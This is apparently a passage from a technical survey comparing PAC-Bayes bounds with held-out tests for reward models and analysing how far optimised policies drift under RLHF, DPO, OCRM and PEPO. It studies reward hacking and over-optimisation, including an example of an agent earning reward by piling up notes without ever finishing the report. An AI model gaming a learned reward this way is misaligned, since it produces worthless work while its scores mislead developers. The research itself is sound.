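A KL penalty does not always prevent this, even when the error is far rarer than the invented citations were. Suppose the reference policy produces a worthless response once in 22,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0. Every other response has a true score and a learned score of 0.5. The model's average error is 0.00005, and it ranks about one pair in 11,000 incorrectly. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worthless response by $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000. It therefore produces that response about half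 the time, and the average true score falls from 0.5 to about 0.25.

Optimizing a learned reward can lower the true value even when the learned reward ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the learned scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that produces A 55% of the time and C otherwise has an average learned score of 0.55. Switching to B every time raises the learned score to 0.6 but lowers the true value from 0.55 to 0.5. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the true expected value. They show that a substitute made by leaving out some terms of the true reward, or by ignoring fine distinctions, usually does not meet this definition.

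In tasks with many steps, small errors can also add up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a simple example in which slightly confusing a means with an end leads to severe misalignment. For instance, people may value research notes only because they help to finish a report. If a reward model gives 1 for the finished report and 0.01 for each note, an agent can earn 2 by collecting 200 notes without ever writing the report. An annotator who compares unfinished work could easily teach the model this error by preferring the attempt with more notes.

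### Adding the missing terms

Researchers who work on bounds can reply that estimation error still matters. It is the part of the error that a developer can reduce by buying more labels, and she needs to know its size to tell whether a model has learned a bias or overfitted. Pukdee and colleagues derive estimation bounds that depend on the margin (how clearly annotators prefer one response to another) and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, no number of labels can show whether A is better than C.

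Bounds can also include the other errors. The theorem by Wills and colleagues includes misspecification by adding $\mathcal I/24$, and Tang and colleagues' reward-shift term already covers errors on responses that the policy comes to favour. Label bias can be included because a model's error against what people want is at most its error on the labels plus the labels' own error. In the example where annotators pick the persuasive response 90% of the time, the bound is 10% plus 26%, or 36%, while the true error is 20%.

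These terms are hard to measure. Estimating the triangle-curl requires several labels for each pair in a set of three. A developer would need about seven labels per pair to distinguish the first cycle from a set that scores can fit, with two standard errors equal to half the curl. Wills and colleagues list building such estimators as future work. The reward-shift term includes the reward model's error, which cannot be observed.

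A developer could instead remove the structural error by changing the model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models that score a pair of responses jointly, requiring only that swapping the two reverses the sign of the score. Such a model can predict all three preferences in the cycle with 73% accuracy. But the policy still has no best response, since every response loses to another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes training as a game between two policies. In the cycle, the solution is to produce each response a third of the time, which wins half of all comparisons against any opponent.

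Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can also make the Bradley-Terry model fit by controlling how the responses are generated. If one generator writes all the preferred responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones, the model fits exactly when a response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. This score reflects the difference between the generators, so it is useful only if the first one writes what people want.

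To estimate label bias, the developer could ask experts to carefully check 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 4 points to the estimated error of the labels, so the limit in the example rises from 36% to about 40%. She could also use the same judgments to measure the finished model's error against the experts directly, which would give a limit of about 24%.

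## Whether a bound tells more than a held-out preference test

A developer can test a finished preference model directly on ordinary preference labels held out from training, instead of relying on a bound computed from the training data. Researchers who use PAC-Bayes bounds want to guarantee a limit on the model's error without setting labels aside for testing, and some also want to explain why the model generalises. Critics reply that a small held-out test gives a tighter upper bound on the error with less work.

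### The test-set bound

Suppose a developer keeps 2,000 comparisons out of training and the finished preference model gets 500 of them wrong. Because training never used these comparisons, the model counts as fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without any KL divergence. With 95% confidence, the population error is at most

$$0.25 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 2{,}000}} \approx 0.277.$$

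The allowance of 2.7 points depends only on the number of comparisons and the confidence level, so it is the same for a linear model and for a network with 400 billion parameters.

John Langford's version of the bound is tighter because it uses the exact distribution of the number of errors. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, state it for $k$ errors in $n$ tests as

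$$\bar e = \sup\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

This is the highest error rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors have probability at least $\delta$. For 500 errors in 2,000 tests, it is 26.6%. A common approximation, the Chernoff bound, uses the largest $p$ satisfying $\mathrm{kl}(k/n\,\|\,p) \le \ln(1/\delta)/n$ and gives 27.4%.

### What the same labels buy

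If the developer has 60,000 comparisons in total, using 2,000 for the test leaves 58,000 for training. If avoidable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, this raises an avoidable error of 5 points only to 5.1.

A PAC-Bayes bound can use all 60,000 comparisons for training, but it reaches a gap of 2.7 points only if the KL divergence is at most 81 nats, or about 15 bytes. A 428-byte update, the smallest that Zhu and colleagues obtained with verifiable rewards, would give a gap of 14 points. A held-out test needs only 75 comparisons to match that. The held-out test also certifies the full model, while the PAC-Bayes bound certifies only the compressed student.

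A bound can give a tighter guarantee than a held-out test when labels are scarce and the developer is choosing from a short list. Suppose she has 500 comparisons and wants the best of 100 prompts for a language model that judges responses. If she chooses with 400 comparisons and tests the winner on the other 100, the gap between the measured error and its upper limit is 12.2 points. If she chooses with all 500 and applies the union bound, the gap is 8.7 points. The second method gives the smaller gap for any list of fewer than 160,000 prompts.

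### Paying for selection

A test set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of error once the developer uses it to make choices. If she tries 100 reward models on the same 2,000 comparisons and deploys the best, the union bound raises the allowance for sampling error from 2.7 to 4.4 points. This assumes that she fixed the list of models beforehand, but developers more often look at each result before deciding what to try next.

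The team can still account for this if it limits what it learns from the test. Suppose it works in 20 rounds and learns each time only whether the latest model beat the previous best. There are about a million possible sequences of results, each leading to one final model, so the allowance is 6.5 points. If the team sees the exact scores, it learns more and the allowance is larger.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so the developer can retrain and recompute the bound as often as she likes without correcting for the number of attempts. She needs a correction only if she uses the same data to choose the prior, and it is usually small. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, calculate that trying 42 million combinations of settings would add at most 0.0006 nats per example to a bound computed on 30,000 examples.

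This is an advantage over careless testing. But if a developer counts the choices she makes using a test set, the margin of error she has to allow for grows only logarithmically with that count, and it starts much smaller than the bound's.

### How much of a hybrid's tightness comes from the data set aside

The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks use a prior trained on part of the data. Let $S_1$ be that part and $S_2$ the remaining $m_2$ examples. The bound, as Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021) write it in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, is

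$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_{S_2}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{S_1}) + \ln(2\sqrt{m_2}/\delta)}{m_2}.$$

Pérez-Ortiz and her co-authors call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a model and to give a tight bound on its error.

The method has produced much tighter bounds than Dziugaite and Roy's. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the MNIST digits, and the bound on its error was 31.6% with a prior centred on random weights and 2.8% with a prior trained on half of the images.

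However, the prior was already good. The network at its centre had a test error of 2.02% before the second stage of training, and the noisy network had the same error afterwards. The KL divergence was only 0.001 nats per image, or about 30 nats in total, so the second half of the data served almost entirely as a test set.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, checked 14 published results of this kind. They used each prior's published test error to calculate the limit that testing the prior on the second part of the data would have given. The test gave a lower limit in 13 cases, by between 0.2 and 4.6 percentage points. For the MNIST network, it was 2.2% instead of 2.8%. They did not rerun the experiments. They also slightly overstated the number of CIFAR-10 photographs available for certification, but correcting this would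 change their limits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The second stage did more on CIFAR-10, because half the images were not enough to train a good prior. The bound became looser as the posterior learned more. The table shows three ways of training the same nine-layer network from a prior with a test error of 25.2%.

| Training objective | KL divergence, nats | Test error | Guaranteed limit |
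|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester's bound | 90 | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| A bound with an adjustable weight on the KL term | 1,500 | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| Training loss plus a tenth of the usual KL penalty | 38,000 | 22.0% | 86.3% |

The same architecture had a test error of 19.5% after ordinary training on nearly all the photographs. If a developer had measured that error on just 2,500 held-out photographs, she could have guaranteed an error of at most about 22%. Her network would have been more accurate than any of the three hybrids and had a lower guaranteed limit on its error.

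### Very small datasets

Self-certification is most likely to improve on a held-out test when labels are scarce. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) took four classification datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and randomly removed up to 98% of the data. They held out 10% of what remained to test ordinary networks, while the self-certified networks used all of it. With at least 75% of the data removed, self-certification gave clearly lower error bounds. When only 92 and 75 examples were left in the two smallest datasets, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the self-certified bounds were below 20% and 50%, respectively.

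The size of the test set explains some of this difference. Ten per cent of 92 examples is about nine, and a network that gets all nine right still has an error limit of 31% at the experiment's confidence level. The self-certified networks trained their priors on 50% to 80% of the data and computed their limits on the remaining 20% to 50% (roughly 18 to 46 examples). A developer with so few labels could hold out more than a tenth. The experiment therefore supports self-certification over a fixed 10% test, but not over a test whose size the developer has chosen well. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), from the same group, found that the best way to divide the data for a hybrid also varies.

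Foong and colleagues got a less favourable result with 30 to 60 examples. They used artificial tasks with one input feature, which were simple enough for a computer to search for the combination of prior, learning algorithm and form of bound that gave the lowest limits. PAC-Bayes was competitive with the Chernoff test bound, but Langford's exact bound was better than both.

Part of the reason is an extra term in the Seeger-Maurer form. When the posterior equals the prior, this form is the Chernoff bound with $\ln(2\sqrt n)/n$ added to the right-hand side, which roughly doubles that side for 30 examples and 90% confidence. Foong and colleagues also show that no bound of the standard PAC-Bayes type reduces to Langford's exact bound when the posterior equals the prior, so a better proof would need a different technique.

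### Whether a bound explains generalisation

A held-out test measures how well a model generalises but doesn't explain why. Supporters of PAC-Bayes argue that a bound does, because it relates the error to how far the posterior had to move from the prior during training.

With 60,000 preference comparisons and a training error of 25%, the Seeger-Maurer form gives an error bound below 50% only if the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is below about 7,850 nats. Coin flips would match at least 75% of the labels with a probability of about $e^{-7{,}850}$. So if the bound is below 50%, a model drawn from the prior is more likely to fit the labels well than coin flips are. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but it doesn't explain why the prior favours models that fit well.

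Picard-Weibel and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest bound any posterior can achieve depends only on how training error is distributed among models drawn from the prior. The architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data affect this minimum only through that distribution. In their view, the bound shows that a model generalises but does not explain why.

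They also calculate that, to guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 images with Catoni's bound, the prior must give a total probability of at least $5\times10^{-11}$ to models with a training error below 1%. A prior that sorted the digits perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, but labelled the groups at random would label them all correctly with a probability of only $10^{-20}$. The prior must therefore contain considerable information about which answers are right.

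Pretrained weights might supply that knowledge for a preference model, and an argument based on compression is more informative than one based on a prior fitted to the same labels. Lotfi and colleagues found that larger language models were more compressible and had better document-level bounds. They conclude that larger models are not simply better at repeating their training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues agree that such results make compression a promising explanation of generalisation, but they credit the choice of prior, not PAC-Bayes theory. The LLaMA2 results also showed that larger models do not always have better bounds.

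A more basic problem is that uniform convergence bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error for every model in a class at once, can fail even when the class contains only models that training would produce. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs examples in which this happens.

A simplified version uses a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, each with one useful feature and 100,000 noise features. The useful feature adds 0.5 to the score of the correct answer on every example. The classifier has also memorised the noise, which adds 1 on each training example but only a random amount of around 0.1, positive or negative, on a new one, so its true error is almost zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the score on each example to $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and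 the classifier gets every one wrong. The reversed dataset was just as likely to occur as the original, so a uniform bound has to allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the error on a dataset and the true error.

The gap here is harmless, since the measured error is higher than the true error. But bounds built from Hoeffding's inequality are nearly symmetrical, so they fail too, unless the developer changes the classifier. Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier that is just as accurate and takes few bits to describe. This may be why bounds for large networks work only after compression or added noise. A held-out test works on the original classifier.

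A bound might still help explain generalization if it ranked models correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 complexity measures with the observed generalization gaps. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, were among the best, and some of these were derived from PAC-Bayes. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some were negatively correlated with the gap.

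Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also found a clear correlation between their bounds and test error in more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST. This is weaker evidence that the bounds explain test error, because the priors were trained on part of the data and the bounds included the error on the rest. A good held-out measurement would show the same correlation. For language models, the main evidence is that Lotfi and colleagues, and later Finzi and colleagues, found that the bounds improve with model size. Size also affects many other things, so this doesn't isolate the cause.

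### How developers test reward models

Evaluations of reward models published in 2025 and 2026 rely on testing. Researchers measure accuracy on labelled pairs, run public benchmarks, and sometimes train policies with the reward model to see whether the policies improve. Liu and colleagues, for example, used all three tests to evaluate VRM, in addition to presenting a theorem.

A benchmark score depends heavily on the format of the questions. Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, where they choose among four responses, than on the original RewardBench, where they choose between two. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the correct response from four only 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent. Much of the drop could therefore come from the format, and the rest from harder or less familiar prompts.

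Small differences between scores can still be meaningful if both models are tested on the same comparisons. Suppose two reward models score 74% and 76% on 2,000 comparisons. The 2.7-point Hoeffding margins around their scores overlap. But if the models disagree on 10% of the comparisons, the standard error of the difference is only 0.7 points, so the 2-point lead is probably real.

Malik and colleagues found that a better benchmark score often did not lead to a better policy. A PAC-Bayes bound on preference error would have the same weakness, because it limits the same quantity, and less tightly than a held-out test does.

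### A test needs independent data too

Like a PAC-Bayes bound, the test-set bound assumes independent comparisons, so the same counting rules apply. If the 2,000 comparisons came from 333 prompts, the allowance rises from 2.7 to 6.7 points. If they came from 40 annotators and the guarantee must cover new annotators, it rises to 19 points. Biased labels also distort test results, as they do training.

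A test is easier to adapt when the distribution changes. The developer can label 2,000 comparisons from the new distribution and get the same 2.7-point allowance, with no divergence term and no λ. Zhu and colleagues use this approach for their policies. If they have labelled data from a new domain that played no part in choosing the model, the compression penalty disappears from their bound and only a Hoeffding term remains, so their guarantee for that domain is a test-set bound.

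### An experiment that would decide the question

A research team could compare the methods by training reward models on 500, 5,000 and 60,000 comparisons. At each size, it would apply a held-out test, a compression bound and a hybrid to the same total number of labels, dividing the labels as it thought best for each method. It would then measure each model's error to within about half a percentage point on another 50,000 comparisons that no method could use. The best method would be the one that gave the lowest valid upper limit on the error of a model worth deploying. On present evidence, the held-out test would almost certainly be best at 60,000 comparisons, but the result at 500 is harder to predict.

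To test whether bounds explain generalisation, researchers could take pairs of reward models with the same held-out error but different description lengths, and measure their errors on new kinds of prompts and with new annotators. If the models with shorter descriptions consistently had lower error, the bound would contain information that the held-out test missed. If they did no better, description length would add nothing to the held-out test for predicting these errors.

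## How large the shift term becomes once a policy is optimised

A held-out test and a plain PAC-Bayes bound apply only to comparisons like those the developer has already collected, not to the responses a policy learns to produce when she later trains it against the preference model. Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF covers those responses by including a term that multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error by the square root of the coverage coefficient $C$. Researchers who use bounds to plan feedback treat this term as a measure of risk. Sceptics can reply that once the policy has changed appreciably, the term is too large for the bound to be informative.

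### From KL divergence to a minimum coefficient

Let $S$ be the distribution of responses in the comparison data and $T$ the distribution of the policy's responses, for the same prompts. With $w$ again the ratio of a response's probability under $T$ to that under $S$, the coefficient $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ equals the average of $w$ over $T$, and the KL divergence is the average of $\ln w$ over $T$. Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

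$$C = \mathbb{E}_T\big[e^{\ln w}\big] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_T[\ln w]} = e^{\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt C \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

If a policy's KL divergence from the policy that supplied the data is 10 nats, the bound multiplies the reward error by at least $e^5$, or about 148. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift term can stay below 1 only if the divergence is below $2\ln 10$, or about 4.6 nats.

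These are minimum values. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, $\sqrt C$ is $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats, and the term reaches 1 at only 2.3 nats.

Pinsker's inequality gives an alternative bound that needs no coverage coefficient. The average error on the policy's responses is at most the average error on the data plus $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The added term reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2 nats, so the bound is vacuous from there. The term also does not shrink as the reward model improves, so at a divergence of 0.5 nats, even a reward model with no error on the data gets a bound of 0.5.

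| KL divergence, nats | Minimum $\sqrt C$ | Minimum shift term, error 0.1 | Minimum shift term, error 0.01 | Pinsker's addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 1.0 |
| 4.6 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 148 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 2,200 | 220 | 3.2 |

When the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, no bound that uses only this error and the KL divergence can guarantee anything beyond 4.6 nats. Suppose the reward model gives the top score to the worst 1% of responses and scores all others correctly, which makes its root-mean-square error 0.1. A policy that produces only those worst responses is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the data. The reward model's average error on them is 1, and the shift term is also exactly 1.

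Policies in experiments can move much further. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and plotted its scores against KL divergence on a scale that runs to 80, presumably in nats. If so, a policy at 40 has a $\sqrt C$ of at least 485 million. Comparable figures for deployed models are scarce.

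### Why the term is hard to measure

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so small changes compound. If each token independently multiplies $C$ by 1.1, $C$ is about 24,000 for a response of 106 tokens and about $5\times10^{20}$ for one of 500 tokens.

The KL divergence is fairly easy to estimate because it is an average of log-ratios. If it is 10 nats and the log-ratios are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 4.5, and 10,000 responses from the policy are enough to estimate the KL divergence to within about 0.1 nats. $C$ is harder to estimate because it is an average of the ratios themselves. Half of that average comes from responses with log-ratios above 30, which occur about once in 250,000 responses from the policy. A sample of 10,000 will probably contain none of them, so the estimate of $C$ will usually be too low and can't be used as an upper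 bound.

Computing the ratios also requires the probability of each response under the policy that generated the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) that developers often lack these probabilities. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, contains responses from many language models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4 whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain.

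The reward error is no easier to find. Barla and colleagues remove the free constant in each prompt's scores by measuring every response against the average response to the same prompt, but the size of a score difference is harder to determine. If 99% of people prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry score difference is 4.6, and if 99.9% do, it is 6.9. In either case, a hundred labels on the pair would usually include at most one vote for B. If the labels are unanimous, the training loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the labels put no upper limit on it.

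Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, make the stronger claim that the reward error can be arbitrarily large even when training has minimised the Bradley-Terry loss perfectly. This is true of the reward's additive constant, which does no harm, and of reward differences where labels are unanimous. Where people disagree, unlimited labels would determine the reward differences, but a developer normally has only one label per pair.

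Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) observe in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that theories of how to choose among a model's samples usually take the reward error in their bounds as given. Their own theory starts from labelled data instead, with two simplifications. The labels mark each response as good or bad, and the training responses and later candidates come from the same reference policy, so there is no shift in responses to bound.

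### What happens when researchers optimise a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced a way to avoid these measurement problems by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from them, and the policy trains against the smaller model. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can track its score as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues summarise the result as a gap between the two models' scores that grows during optimisation. This is the standard demonstration of over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

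Later experiments reproduced the pattern in other settings. Ackermann and colleagues built a small example in which a policy chooses points in a square and a network with four hidden units learns the reward. As the policy moved, the network's accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined.

DPO also over-optimises. Barla and colleagues trained several language models by DPO and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model to the initial one. This win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on evaluation data was not the best one, so a developer who relied on held-out preference loss would have deployed a worse policy than she could have.

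The damage is usually far smaller than the bound allows. In the summarisation experiments, ordinary RLHF still raised the win rate against reference summaries from 17.8% to 62.9%. The bound covers the worst possible placement of the reward model's errors, but real errors are probably more scattered, and some lower the score of bad responses.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues try to reduce the shift without new labels. Their argument depends on the reward model being too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary training makes such a model most accurate on the responses that were common in the original data, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Optimising the policy, however, requires a reward model that is accurate on the policy's current responses.

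Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights. The weight of a comparison is the product of the ratios $w$ for its two responses, so pairs that the current policy might produce count for more. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that weighted training finds from $m$ comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the best parameters in the class for the current policy's responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem limits the excess loss on those responses by

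$$\mathcal L_T(\tilde\theta)-\mathcal L_T(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak R_m + W\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $\ell_{\max}$ the largest possible loss and $\mathfrak R_m$ the Rademacher complexity of the reward model's score differences.

The bound shrinks with more data, but $W$ makes it vacuous for most trained policies. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments and a largest loss of 5, the second term is about $0.026\,W$ at 95% confidence. This exceeds the loss from guessing, 0.69, once $W$ is above 27. Because each comparison contains two responses, $W$ is at least $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the bound becomes vacuous by a KL of about 1.6 nats. The theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed before the developer sees the comparisons, but in OCRM they depend on a policy trained against a reward model fitted to those same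 comparisons.

To reduce the variance from such uneven weights, Ackermann and colleagues cap the ratio at 10 and raise the result to the power 0.001. A comparison whose correct weight is $e^{-100}$ then gets a weight of about 0.9, and no comparison gets more than about 1.002. The language experiments therefore test a very mild correction, and the theorem does not apply to it. Only the example with points in a square used the full weights.

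They alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model. At each stage they reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses. The table shows how often it preferred the final responses to reference responses.

| Task and base model | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | OCRM, three stages |
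|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (mean of three runs) | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat the other two methods in every row, although the gains on chat were small and came from single runs. In another test, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining the reward model added about a fifth to the running time.

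It is less clear that correcting the reward model caused the gains. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary RLHF reached a win rate of 59.6% and the full OCRM method 71.7%. Resetting the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. That change lets the policy move further from the data without making the reward model more accurate there, so the shift term predicts greater risk. The win rate rose anyway, probably because the original penalty was stricter than necessary. Ackermann and colleagues found that a weaker penalty also improved ordinary RLHF, though not to the level of OCRM.

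### Fresh comparisons and limits on movement

The most direct remedy is to label responses from the current policy. By the earlier rule for mixing labels, if a share $s$ of the labelled responses comes from that policy, $C$ is at most $1/s$. When half of them do, $\sqrt C$ is at most 1.4, so a reward error of 0.1 gives a shift term of at most 0.14. If the developer collects new labels in each of five rounds and moves the policy by 2 nats per round, the minimum $\sqrt C$ is 2.7 in each round, compared with 148 for a single move of 10 nats.

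The new labels must contain new information about what people want. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with a method that samples new responses and labels them automatically, treating the policy's most frequent answer as the preferred one. On summaries with the Pythia 1B model, the second method's average win rate was 57.1%, lower than that of ordinary RLHF. Such labels reduce the coverage coefficient but may not reduce the reward error on the new responses.

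A developer can also restrict how far the policy moves. A limit on the KL divergence alone does not limit $C$, because a few responses with enormous ratios can raise $C$ while adding little to the KL divergence. The KL penalty does limit it if the learned score lies between 0 and 1, the reference policy supplied the data, and training finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a given prompt, the resulting ratios can differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which implies

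$$\sqrt C \le \cosh\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big).$$

This is 6.1 for $\beta = 0.2$, 74 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 11,000 for $\beta = 0.05$. With a reward error of 0.1, the shift term is guaranteed to be below 1 only if $\beta$ is above about 0.17.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same kind of exponential dependence in a different way. They show that the true reward lost by optimising a learned score depends on $e^{(\hat r - r^*)/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ squares this factor for a given error. In the earlier example, the policy produces a worthless response about half the time at $\beta = 0.05$, but only about once in 150 attempts at $\beta = 0.1$.

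A strong penalty also restricts good changes. For an optimal policy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in learned reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. This exact result replaces an earlier rule of thumb that the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gain of 0.3 requires the two divergences to add up to 6 nats.

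Picking the best of $N$ samples from the data-collecting policy limits $C$ to at most $N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$. For 16 samples, $\sqrt C$ is at most 2.9, so a reward error of 0.1 gives a term of at most 0.29. With the same error, the term stays below 1 for up to 199 samples. This fits Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results. Hanneke and colleagues' analysis suggests that a few samples can be enough. If a fifth of the reference policy's responses are good, 15 samples contain at least one good response with 95% probability, though the selector still has to pick it.

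In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summaries and safety, best-of-$N$ came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence. Two common training methods, PPO and GRPO, achieved only a fraction of that gain in reward. A developer who trains a policy may therefore accept more shift than the improvement requires. However, best-of-$N$ requires $N$ samples for every answer.

### Averaged and pessimistic rewards

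Averaging several reward models reduces the reward error, the other factor in the shift term. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward of a policy trained on the average of $n$ models approaches the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. They assume that the models are independent draws whose errors average to zero for every response.

Averaging 16 such models, each with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, reduces the error to 0.025 and raises the limit from 4.6 to 7.4 nats. The limit grows with the logarithm of $n$, so each further quadrupling of $n$ adds only 1.4 nats.

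Reward models trained on the same comparisons will also share some errors, such as scoring confident wrong answers too highly. If half of the mean squared error is shared by all the models, even an infinite ensemble raises the limit only to 5.3 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

Pessimism changes which policy the coverage coefficient refers to. Suppose a developer has a cautious score $\hat r$ that never exceeds the true one, and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximises it with the usual KL penalty. Write $\hat J$ for the objective with the cautious score and $J^*$ for the objective with the true score. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$,

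$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \le J^*(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi) \le J^*(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] \le \sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,L}.$$

The first step holds because $\hat J$ never exceeds $J^*$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. $L$ is the cautious score's mean squared error on the data. The coefficient now depends on how well the data cover a good policy, instead of how well they cover the policy that training produced. With 10,000 equally common responses, $\sqrt C$ is 10 for a policy that chooses evenly among the best 100, and can reach 100 for a policy that always gives the same response.

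Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, applies this idea to DPO without knowing which policy generated the data. It divides the comparisons into several subsets and trains a separate adapter on each, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability any adapted model assigns it, after an adjustment for each prompt, and rescales the results. A response to which only one model gives a high probability therefore becomes rare. Like averaging, this doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share.

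Their guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses that can be sampled one by one. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of responses and exponentially with the range of the reward. For one prompt with 10,000 responses, a reward between 0 and 1, and the coefficient of 100 from the last example, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would require about 3 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires 75 models in this case, while the experiments worked best with two or three.

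The experimental results are more encouraging. With enough models in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. PEPO's best checkpoints beat the initial model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral. The better of two other pessimistic methods, which assume some knowledge of the policy that collected the data, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. These experiments used a token-by-token approximation of the combined probabilities, so they support the general approach more than the theorem.

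### How to test whether the bound predicts degradation

Almost any quantity that grows during training would correlate with over-optimisation, so over-optimisation alone does not show that the shift term is a good predictor. A stricter test could use a gold reward model, which makes the reward error and the later overestimate observable. The actual amplification is the average overestimate on the policy's responses divided by the root-mean-square error on the original data. If the overestimate were 0.3 at 10 nats and the original error 0.1, the amplification would be 3, while the bound allows for at least 148.

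Even a bound that is 50 times too high could rank policies correctly. The team could test this with policies that have the same KL divergence but different coverage coefficients, such as one that changes many responses slightly and one that occasionally writes something extremely unlikely. In a simulation with a short list of possible responses, it could compute the coefficients exactly. The shift term would be useful if it were better than the KL divergence and held-out accuracy at predicting which policy had the larger overestimate.

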